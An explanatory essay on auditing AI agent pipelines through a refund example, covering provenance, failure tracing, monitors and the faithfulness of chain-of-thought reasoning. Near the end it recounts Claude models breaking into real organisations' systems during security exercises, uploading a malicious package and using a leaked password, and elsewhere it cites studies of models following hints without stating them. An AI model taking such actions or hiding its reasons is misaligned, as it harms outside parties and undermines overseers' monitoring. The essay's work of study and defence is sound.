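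Software can add many of the links automatically. In Souza and colleagues' system, developers put one line above each tool's code, and the system then saves the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the model does the same for prompts and replies. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) uses the same scheme, in which a tool call "used" its arguments and "generated" its result, and a model call "used" its prompt and "generated" its response.

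But a "used" link doesn't show that an input affected the output. W3C gives the example of a painter who uses some paint by mixing it but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from it. PROV has a separate relation for derivation but doesn't specify how to establish it. If step 2 had put ten documents into the prompt, the graph would link all ten to step 3 as "used" without showing which one led to the full refund. An investigator can use the graph to identify possible causes, but she still has to test them.

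Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to extend the graph to the people and companies behind each component. They are particularly worried about "skills", add-ons that outsiders write for agents. Every skill may pass its own safety review while the combination breaks a rule, and then each supplier can blame another. They define the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as:

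κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. Suppose the pipeline overpays with probability 0.95 when the old policy is in the store and 0.05 when it isn't. The contribution of whoever should have removed the policy is then 0.90. Hu and colleagues assign responsibility in proportion to this contribution, but only to parties who could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They assign any remaining responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap but didn't.

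They accept that κ is a theoretical quantity that investigators can only approximate with replays and controlled removals. Their experiments don't measure it for any party. They trained monitors to predict from the early part of a run whether it would fail, and the monitors beat random guessing on four benchmarks. These predictions are useful for stopping a run in time, but they don't establish who caused the failure, so the "requires" in the title is stronger than the evidence supports. A more modest part of the proposal, a list of who built or maintains each component, needs no probabilities. The shop could write one in an afternoon, and it might show that customer service, not the developer, is responsible for the policy store.

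### Storage, privacy and other firms' components

OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default, citing high storage costs, legal requirements, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. Hu and colleagues consider the objection that extra records favour rich companies and slow down useful systems. They reply that a lack of trust, not record-keeping, is holding agents back. That may be right for the industry, but small companies would still have to pay for the records.

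Some of the storage is unnecessary. Suppose an agent adds one page to its history at every step and sends the whole history to the model each time. After 29 steps, about the average number of model calls in TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, complete copies of the inputs take up 1 + 2 + … + 29 = 435 pages, but only 29 of those pages are different. Storing each page once, with a list of the pages that went into each call, preserves the exact inputs in about a fifteenth of the space. Shortening long messages is riskier, because a reader may later think the model saw only the shortened version. If the shop does this, it should mark the cuts.

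For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The shop could then let every engineer see the timings but let only the staff who handle complaints open the customer's message. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces, and OpenTelemetry's design allows the content to be stored even when its trace is not kept.

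Chen and colleagues largely avoided the privacy problem by using public tasks and a browser with no personal history, and by filtering and checking the traces before release. A shop has real customers, whose complaints may mention an illness or a home address. The shop can remove such details before storing a complaint, or replace the complaint with a hash, a short code computed from the text. A hash lets someone check whether a given text is the one the pipeline used, but nobody can use it to reread the complaint or rerun step 3. The policy contains no personal data, so the shop can store it in full.

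Some items also need to be kept longer than others. The shop may want to delete complaints fairly soon after any legal minimum period ends, but it should keep old policies for as long as anyone might question a refund. It should move the 2025 edition out of the store and into an archive that the pipeline doesn't search, because deleting it would leave every old trace pointing to a document that no longer exists.

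However much the shop spends, it can save only what it sends to a model provider and what comes back, not what happens in between. It should record the model that answered as well as the one it requested, since a general name such as "gpt-4" can point to a specific version such as "gpt-4-0613". If the provider later withdraws that version, even a perfect record won't allow an exact re-run. A gateway, a program that relays requests to outside models, is a convenient place to record them. But Wang points out that it misses searches, planning and tool calls inside the application, as well as any model call that bypasses it. For a supplier's score, the shop can save the data it sent, the score and the time, but the contract has to provide for anything more.

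### Fields for the refund questions

The last column compares each list of fields with the five-row trace of the refund run.

| Question | Fields it needs | What the refund trace has |
|---|---|---|
| Why did step 3 decide on €200 rather than €40? | Exact input to step 3, with the edition of the policy | The 2025 edition and the words "full refund", but not the exact input |
| Why did the search return the old policy? | Query, ranked documents, editions, dates of validity, search settings | The query and one document; no sign of whether the store held the 2026 edition |
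| Would step 3 have chosen €40 with the 2026 policy? | Exact input, text of both editions, model and prompt versions, temperature | Order value and a summary of the input; no versions or settings |
| Could the pipeline have asked a colleague first? | Tools and hand-offs available at each step | Nothing |
| Which other refunds used the old policy? | Policy edition in every run, linked to the payments | The edition for this run only |
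| Did the shop's rules allow the payment? | Policy in force, spending limit, approver, source of the authority | The amount, €200; not the €100 limit or any approval |
| Can the customer keep the €200? | Terms shown at checkout, order date, delivery record | Only her complaint; the web team has the terms and the warehouse has the delivery date |
| Who has to correct the policy store? | List of components and the people who maintain them | Nothing |

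## Why a complete log can leave the question open

Filling every gap in that last column will help, as the experiments with missing inputs showed. A clerk with the full record would soon find the old policy, but she could still be wrong about why the shop paid €200.

Ananny and Crawford's 2018 article *Seeing without Knowing* criticises the belief that people who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to hold it to account. It lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Some are political. For example, openness achieves little when nobody has the power to act on what they see. Another is that transparency can favour seeing over understanding, which is close to the clerk's problem. Seeing inside a pipeline may not be enough for at least five reasons, and better records help with some of them much more than with others.

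### Two explanations for one trace

Suppose the instructions for step 3 include the line "Be generous to unhappy customers". The clerk now has two possible explanations for the €200. In the first, the model applied the percentage in the policy, so the old policy caused the overpayment. In the second, the model would have paid in full anyway because of the line about generosity. Leaving randomness aside, this is what step 3 would do under each:

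| Input to step 3 | If the old policy caused the €200 | If the model would have paid it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 policy, with the line (the actual run) | €200 | €200 |
| 2026 policy, with the line | €40 | €200 |
| 2025 policy, without the line | €200 | €200 |
| 2026 policy, without the line | €40 | €40 |

The trace contains only the first row, where the two explanations agree. Even a complete trace can't show which one is right, because they differ only about runs that never happened. If f is the function that step 3 computes, the trace gives one value, f(x). The clerk's question is about f(x′), where x′ is the same input with the 2026 policy. Knowing f(x) isn't enough to determine f(x′), because many functions agree at x but differ at x′. Since step 3 has no readable rule, the practical way to find f(x′) is to run step 3 on x′.

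The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. Taking the old policy out of the store stops the overpayments if the first is correct, but if the second is, the next customer with a late €200 order still gets €200. In that case, deleting only the line about generosity wouldn't help either, since the 2025 policy is enough by itself. Someone who tested one change at a time would conclude that neither the policy nor the line mattered.

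The trace may also include the model's reasoning, but a model could write "the policy grants a full refund" under either explanation, and the reasons models state don't always match what produced their answers. Traces from other runs are more useful. If some runs with the same instructions received the 2026 policy and ended in a 20% refund, the first explanation becomes much more likely, although the customers in those runs will have written different complaints.

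The order of the steps is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the critical error in long runs, does not automatically blame the earliest suspicious step. An agent might waste part of its budget early and misunderstand something later. The waste is responsible only if it plausibly stopped the agent from avoiding the later mistake, and no log entry records whether it did.

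Some dependence between steps is visible in the text, for instance when a later step repeats a number from an earlier one. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace how errors passed from step to step, then used those links to look for the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. The model found the exact step in 52.7% of runs with the links, and in 40.2% when it had the same candidate steps and their text but no links. The links therefore help, but they are still a model's interpretation of the trace. They can show that step 3 used the old policy, but the clerk already knew that.

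Careful readers can find the decisive step in a failed run from its log. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, labelled that step in 102 failed runs of coding agents. They tested 30 of the labels by replacing the labelled step with a corrected one, keeping everything before it, and letting the agent continue. The agent succeeded all 30 times. However, they had kept only runs with exactly one failing test, which are unusually clear cases. They also point out that the result doesn't show that the labelled step was the only cause.

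### Steps that never happened

The refund trace doesn't record that the pipeline didn't check the policy's date or ask a colleague about a payment above €100. A reader can notice a missing step only by comparing the trace with something else, such as a rule, a design document or a run that went well. The missing approval matters because the shop's rules require it. Without such a standard, the list of omissions would be endless, since the pipeline also didn't do many irrelevant things, such as telephone the courier.

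*AbsenceBench* (2025) gave language models a document and a copy with parts deleted, and asked what was missing. The models performed poorly, even though simple rules are enough to solve the task. Newer models may well do better, but *AbsenceBench* warns that a model could solve its task and still overlook subtler gaps, such as missing evidence or a skipped step in an argument.

One proposed reason is that language models attend to parts of their input, and a gap gives them nothing to attend to. Placing markers where text was missing recovered much of the loss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check AI-written clinical notes, explains that a reviewer can't do this because anyone who knew where to put the marker would already have found the omission. In that study, 32.2% of suspected wrong doses survived a further check, compared with 24.6% of suspected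 fabrications and 6.1% of suspected omissions. The last figure could mean that most of the suspected omissions were false alarms, or that real ones are hard to prove because the judge can't quote a missing sentence, whereas it can quote a fabricated one.

The same study also ran an automated search for better instructions to the judge, and the best-performing instructions had the judge work through a list of items. For the refund, the judge might check whether the policy was valid on the order date, whether the search returned any other edition, and whether anyone approved a payment above €100. The shop can then record a "no" for each missing step, but the list won't cover omissions that nobody thought of.

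### Mistakes that look like ordinary data

Unlike a crashed tool, the 2025 policy produced no error message. It was a genuine document in good English, and nothing about its form would have caused step 3 to reject it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases in which one agent produces a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid input. It cites Barrak's study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, where a flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

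Checks inside the pipeline can repeatedly miss such an error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent recorded a room's nightly price as the total for two nights. Later steps checked the budget and corrected the amount for food and activities, but the room price stayed wrong.

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how often errors spread without a visible sign. They gave a team of agents 32 tasks with attached files, such as spreadsheets, reports and images. They then reran the team on damaged versions of what it had extracted from the files. For example, they swapped columns, changed units or added a watermark, and kept everything else fixed. With three language models, this produced 614 pairs of clean and damaged runs.

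To compare the two runs in a pair, they reduced each event to a signature, such as which agent came next, or which tool ran and whether it succeeded. They then counted the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions (ED) that would turn one list of signatures, S, into the other, S̃, and divided by the length of the longer list:

d = ED(S, S̃) / max(|S|, |S̃|)

A value of 0 means both runs took the same route, and 1 means the routes had nothing in common. The refund run would score 0 against a run with the right policy, because the same five steps succeed in the same order. In one of the spreadsheet tasks, stray symbols in the number cells lengthened a run from three steps to nine. Counting one event per step, d is at least 6/9, or 0.67, even though the final answer stayed the same.

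Across all the damaged runs, the route turned out to be a weak guide to the result:

| | Same result as the clean run | Different result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same route | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different route | 40.3% | 39.9% |

A monitor that flagged every change of route would have flagged 80.2% of these runs. Half of its flags would have been for runs that recovered, and it would have missed 28% of the runs whose result changed (15.3% of all runs, out of 55.2%). Token use was no better as a warning, because silent failures used about as many tokens as clean runs, while runs that took a detour and recovered used a median of 1.5 times as many. A strict token limit could therefore stop a run that was about to correct itself and let a silent failure through.

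Mazhar and colleagues damaged the data on purpose every time, so these percentages don't measure how often live pipelines fail. The signatures also leave out the content of messages and documents. Someone who opened the extracted table and knew the correct column order might have spotted the swap. The result mainly shows a weakness in monitoring for failed tools, repeated attempts and high costs, which Mazhar and colleagues say is what the usual safeguards do.

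### What readers overlook

Somebody then has to read the content, and more detail doesn't always help them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the classic evidence for this, reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices using a simple statistical model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom in the New York version, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, but everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high.

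In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. People who saw the two-fact version were best at guessing what the model would predict, but seeing the formula didn't help people notice when the prediction was unreasonable.

The effect was also easy to remove. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they saw the model's, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the difference returned except among those who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely cause is information overload, with the numbers in the formula distracting people from the odd apartment.

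The participants were members of the public doing paid online tasks, and a formula is much shorter than a trace, so the effect may be different for engineers reading logs. Both remedies are easy enough to copy anyway. The clerk can write down €40 before she opens the trace, and the software can mark the 2025 policy as expired.

Traces are far longer than anything in those experiments. The coding runs *TrajAudit* covers often have 20 to more than 100 steps, and the average step has over 5,000 characters. A 100-step run would contain about 500,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel. Tool output often makes up more than 70% of the text.

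Language models read faster than people, but they also do worse on long traces. Deng and colleagues used Who&When, the benchmark that stores agents' outputs without their inputs. Their method was the best of eight at every length, but found the exact step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps, compared with 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32. Part of that drop is expected, because a random guess is right 5% of the time among 20 steps and 1% among 100.

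Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In the median run, the agents continued for 48 steps after the error that led to the failure. The best of six methods identified the exact step of that error in 24.1% of the runs. On a sample of 200 runs, the same method reached 31.5% with the best of five language models, so a stronger model helps, but the method still missed the exact step in most runs.

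Length is probably only one of the causes. All six methods did worse on every group of longer runs than on the shortest group, but the best method scored higher on the longest group (23.6%) than on the second-longest (18.6%). The groups also contained different mixtures of tasks, so Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of length.

People also disagreed about these runs. When two annotators read the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of the pairs, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *TRAJDEBUG* reports better agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect) of 0.91 on one set of tasks, but only 0.67 on another with longer runs and a lot of code. Some of the disagreement may arise because a failure need not have a single decisive step. Whatever the cause, language models' low scores on long runs partly reflect uncertainty about the right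 answer.

### When there are too many runs to read

All of this assumes that someone has opened the right trace. The shop learned about the €200 payment from a complaint, but few customers will complain about receiving too much money, so it may want a monitor that picks out suspicious runs. Suppose the pipeline handles 10,000 runs a month and 1% of them fail. The monitor catches 60% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good runs:

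- failures with a flag: 60% of 100 = 60
- good runs with a flag: 10% of 9,900 = 990
- share of flags that are real: 60 / 1,050 = 5.7%

At ten minutes per flag, the staff would spend 175 hours finding 60 failures. Another 40 would remain among the 8,950 runs that nobody opened. After a few dozen false alarms in a row, people will probably start to close flags without checking them carefully, and then they will miss some of the 60% of failures that the monitor flags.

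Catching more failures would barely raise the share of flags that are real. A monitor that caught all 100 failures but flagged 10% of the good runs would raise 1,090 flags, of which 9.2% would be real. If it caught only 60 but flagged 1% of the good runs, it would raise 159 flags, of which 38% would be real. When failures are rare and staff time is short, it is usually better to reduce false alarms first, unless missing even one failure would be worse than weeks of wasted checking.

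Organisations can also hide information by disclosing too much. Ananny and Crawford discuss organisations that make so much material visible that the important part is hard to find. A company could give an auditor 10,000 complete and accurate traces and still not answer her question.

### What searchable records can fix

Engineers who build observability tools reasonably reply that nobody should be reading 10,000 traces. If every step records a structured event with searchable fields, people can ask questions that the program's developers didn't foresee. That ability is close to OpenTelemetry's test of observability.

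The reply works best against the problem of volume. Once the clerk suspects the 2025 policy, one search finds every payment based on it, and the shop doesn't need a monitor for that fault. Search can also help before anyone suspects a cause. If she groups refunds for late deliveries by percentage, a cluster at 100% will stand out, even though every run in it has the status "success".

The same search finds some mistakes that look like ordinary data, if the relevant value has its own field. The mistake about the hotel room would be easy to find if the pipeline stored the nightly price, the number of nights and the total separately, and somebody thought to compare them. It would be much harder to find in a paragraph of text.

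Searching a log leaves readers with less to read, but it can leave out the part they need. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of log analysis that if an early filter discards the decisive part of a run, later analysis can't recover it. *TrajAudit* reduces this risk by collapsing long tool outputs while letting the model reopen any of them.

Missing steps are harder to detect. The auditor can search for payments above €100 with no approval only because she knows such payments need one, and approvals given by phone still won't appear in the log.

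Searching past runs is least useful for testing the clerk's two explanations. She can look for runs in which step 3 received both the 2026 policy and the line about generosity. If the store has returned the 2025 edition every time, no such run exists, and the shop will have to create one.

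## How far to trust a model's stated reasons

Before anyone creates that run, the clerk can read the reasoning the model wrote at step 3, if the trace includes it, or ask the model why it chose €200. Either way, she gets an answer in plain English within a minute, but it may not be true.

### Reasons before the decision and after it

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In step 3 of the pipeline, the model first generates this written reasoning from the input, then generates the decision from the input and the reasoning together. The reasoning can therefore influence the decision.

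If the clerk asks for an explanation afterwards, the model writes it from x, y and her question. The shop has already paid, so this can't have caused the payment. The explanation need not be based on whatever calculation led to €200, and may just be a reason that would make €200 sensible.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from research on the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model partly used a stored pattern, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, without mentioning the pattern.

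Reasoning written before a decision is more likely to be a real cause of it. In one experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to decide whether to move log files, some of which were locked. With its own reasoning, it never moved the locked file. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with text written for a version of the run in which the file was unlocked. One small model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, and another in 41 of 104. When the file really was unlocked, they had moved it in 45 and 41 cases, so the replacement text reproduced nearly all of the behaviour.

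But a model's reasoning can come before its answer without determining it. The model may lean towards an answer from the start and write steps that lead there. Barez and colleagues also describe a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would give a different result, so the model must have done some of its reasoning outside them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, including cases where a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently for each.

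The clerk may not have the model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, according to suppliers' documentation as of May 2026, OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of their reasoning, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default.

### The hint test

It is hard to show that a stated reason is false when nobody knows the true one. The hint test solves this by planting a cause:

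1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to another answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". Change nothing else.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to C. Some switches happen by chance, so a careful study also measures how often the model picks C without the cue.
4. Read the reasoning, or have another model read it, and note whether it mentions the cue as a reason.
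5. Divide the number of switches with a mention by the number of all switches.

The shop could test step 3 in the same way, by adding "Be generous to unhappy customers" to the instructions and checking whether the reasoning mentions that line when the refund goes up.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of models' stated reasons in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged the examples in the prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter on the real question too, and when it was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning supported whichever answer they had picked and didn't mention the pattern.

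In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a different hint test by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without that training. The training seems to help, but the difference between DeepSeek-R1's two results shows how much the rate depends on the test.

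In the newest broad measurement, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 difficult science questions it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, so that fewer changes of answer would come from guessing. A simple hint placed a wrong answer in the data around the question. They measured how often each model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it gave the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5.

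They then hid the wrong answer behind a calculation. For example, the model might have to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. That gives 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C. With these hints, the difference fell to nearly zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, though it received another type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but it almost always wrote out the calculation.

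Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the other models failed to work out the complex hints or whether having to reason openly made them less likely to use hints they could work out. Either way, a strong model in 2026 can still follow a simple cue and leave it out of its stated reasons.

### Does written reasoning explain anything?

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning alone is not an explanation, and they set four conditions for a faithful one. For example, if the model wrote at step 3, "The policy grants a full refund, so I will pay €200," that sentence alone would not explain the payment.

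- **Causal relevance:** the sentence matters to the result. If the model would still pay €200 after someone changed it to "The policy grants no refund", it fails.
- **Causal dependence:** the decision really rests on the stated reasoning, with no unstated motive doing the work.
- **Completeness:** the text includes every important cause. If the line about generosity also mattered, it should appear.
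- **Soundness:** the steps follow from each other by the standards of good reasoning.

Researchers too often ignore the possibility that a model's stated reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, according to a review of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument relied on the reasoning being faithful. Among medical papers, the share was 14 out of 35. GPT-4o classified the papers, with manual checks in the high-stakes fields.

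In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test doesn't distinguish false reasoning from incomplete reasoning. They ran it on three small models and, like earlier studies, found that the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where a model switched its answer. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

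They also sampled the same question repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in metadata, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. Even the 90% figure is weaker support than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of attempts would reach 89% over 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and the clerk has only one reasoning text for the payment she is investigating.

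The distinction between false and incomplete reasons is still useful, but an incomplete reason can also mislead the clerk. "The policy grants a full refund" would be true even if the line about generosity was enough by itself to produce the decision, and a clerk who relied on that reason would correct only the policy.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes a more positive case. It gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might catch misbehaviour. The first, necessity, is that a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. The second reason, propensity, is that models tend to think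 out loud even when they don't need to.

Dhoot and colleagues' results with complex hints support the view that models think out loud both from need and from habit. Models mostly stopped concealing their use of a hint when the hint required a calculation. Even with types of hint that a model could work out silently, it used the hint without showing the work in at most 30% of cases. The habit is less dependable than the need, because further training could remove it.

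The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues support using written reasoning for monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues accept that it is incomplete. They mostly discuss different jobs. A monitor can succeed if the model writes one incriminating sentence, but the clerk needs to know that the reason she reads is the one that led to the decision. The argument from necessity doesn't help her much either, because a model can easily read "full refund" and copy the price of an order without writing out any steps.

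Reasoning can also become less informative when developers shorten it to save money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. On one set of science questions, the average score for how completely and clearly the reasoning led to the output fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Further training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. A shop that changes to a cheaper model should therefore repeat the hint test, since the old result may no longer apply.

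### Reasons that pass through a hand-off

A model in a pipeline can report its reasons accurately and still mislead the clerk. Suppose step 2 had passed on only a summary, "Late deliveries: full refund", instead of the document. Step 3 could truthfully write that the policy grants a full refund, but it couldn't mention the 2025 edition because the summary left out the date. If step 5 then told the customer that "our current policy" applied, the mistake would sound more certain than at step 3. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents also store unchecked reasoning in memory, where it can affect later decisions.

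Models' stated reasoning seems less likely to acknowledge the influence of material from tools, even when the models can see where it came from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also contained a sign of the user's preference, such as a profile or some emails, with the same text placed either in the user's message or in a tool result. The researchers checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

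All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. To find out how often a preference has an unstated effect, they combined two rates:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half of the answers follow the preference and this is stated in the reasoning for 40% of those, the unstated share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers. In the experiment, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

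Models also stated the decision more often when given a plain summary of the preference than when they had to infer it from raw emails or notes. Summaries in a pipeline may therefore make an influence easier to spot while hiding its source.

Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information did not reliably narrow the gap between tools and users. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the user's message. The cues were personal preferences, so the figures may not carry over to refund policies. A second judging model gave different absolute rates but reproduced the main findings.

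### Checking what the model said against what it did

Although the clerk can't see a model's motives, she can check whether it did what it said it would. For each stated intention she looks for the matching action, then the tool's reply, then evidence outside the pipeline that something changed. Suppose the reasoning at step 3 had contained these three intentions:

| Stated intention | Action in the trace | Tool result | State afterwards |
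|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the customer €200 | Payment request for €200 | "Payment complete" | The bank shows €200 sent |
| Ask a colleague to approve, as this is above €100 | None | None | No approval on file |
| Record the refund on the order | Update to the order | "Success" | The order shows no refund |

The model never acted on the second intention. It acted on the third, and the tool reported success, but the order didn't change, which a reader couldn't tell from the tool's reply alone.

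The result of this check depends heavily on how the model states its intention. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and compared their stated decisions with their actual moves. When a simple program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the two appeared to differ in 22% to 26% of cases. When the models put their decision on a separate, labelled line, the two differed in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. Most of the apparent contradictions arose because the reasoning discussed several moves and the program picked the wrong one. A shop that wants to automate the check should therefore ask the model to put its decision in a fixed field.

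The rate can be much higher for other tasks. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested tasks that always required an outside tool. One version of the model Qwen3-235B sometimes judged correctly that it needed a tool but didn't use one. This was more common, by 43 percentage points, than using a tool after judging that none was needed. For the version that reasons before acting, the difference was 2 points.

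A model's decision may also not follow from its reasoning, so this is worth checking. In one of Wang's poker hands, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and wrote down a rule to raise above about 22%. It then decided to call instead, because the hand seemed "marginal". Mistakes like this made up a third of the errors Wang could interpret for that model, and nearly all were too cautious. An equivalent mistake in the refund run would be writing that the policy grants 20% of €200, or €40, and then paying €60.

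A run can pass all these checks and still contain a false reason, because a €200 payment is consistent with both of the clerk's explanations.

### How Anthropic revised its first reading

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Their reasoning regularly suggested that they believed the real targets were part of the simulation, and Anthropic at first thought this was why they had attacked.

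In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that view. The company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the behaviour to reasoning biased towards evidence that justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose transcript was good evidence of what it did. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password that one of them leaked to enter a company's database. The transcript also showed that the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, but not whether it acted because of that belief.

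Anthropic also investigated the incident in several other ways. In one, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly called the evidence real at only 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise signs that the systems were real but read them differently in context.

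Investigators also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they strengthened the signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, more doubt should have led to fewer attacks. The belief still mattered, because the model always abandoned its original route to the upload when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

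Asking the model for its reasons was less helpful. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. When investigators asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. Its answers also changed abruptly after a compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary. After the second compaction, the share of answers that acknowledged a real-world effect rose from near zero to about 40%.

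Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools that examine a model's internals for unstated knowledge gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive. Anthropic was investigating its own product and relied heavily on language models to grade the results. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently.

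Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave a reason that matched its behaviour better. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When investigators added a record confirming that the company was real, they barely changed how often the model continued (69% before, 67% after). When they challenged its assumption about permission, the rate fell to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a direct instruction from the operator.

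Written reasoning can also mislead its readers. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, and about 50% when investigators removed the reasoning. The clerk can guard against this by reading the actions and tool results first and writing down her own explanation before she reads the model's.

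## Tracing a decision back through several models

A credit-scoring model turns someone's financial record into a number, with no written reasoning to check. A lender's system then turns that number into an approval or a refusal. The usual explanation of such a model is an attribution, which divides responsibility for an outcome among inputs, models or steps. When the scoring model and the lender's system belong to different companies, neither company can see every step between a late payment and a refused loan.

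### How the Shapley value divides a change

Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, use a sales forecast to show the basic difficulty. A model predicted a price of $2 and a volume of 16 units, which makes $32 of sales. The actual figures were $1, 10 units and $10. How much each error contributes to the $22 gap depends on which is corrected first. If an analyst corrects the price first, sales fall from $32 to $16, so the price accounts for $16 and the volume for the other $6. If she corrects the volume first, the volume accounts for $12 and the price for $10. Both calculations are correct, but they give different answers about which error was bigger.

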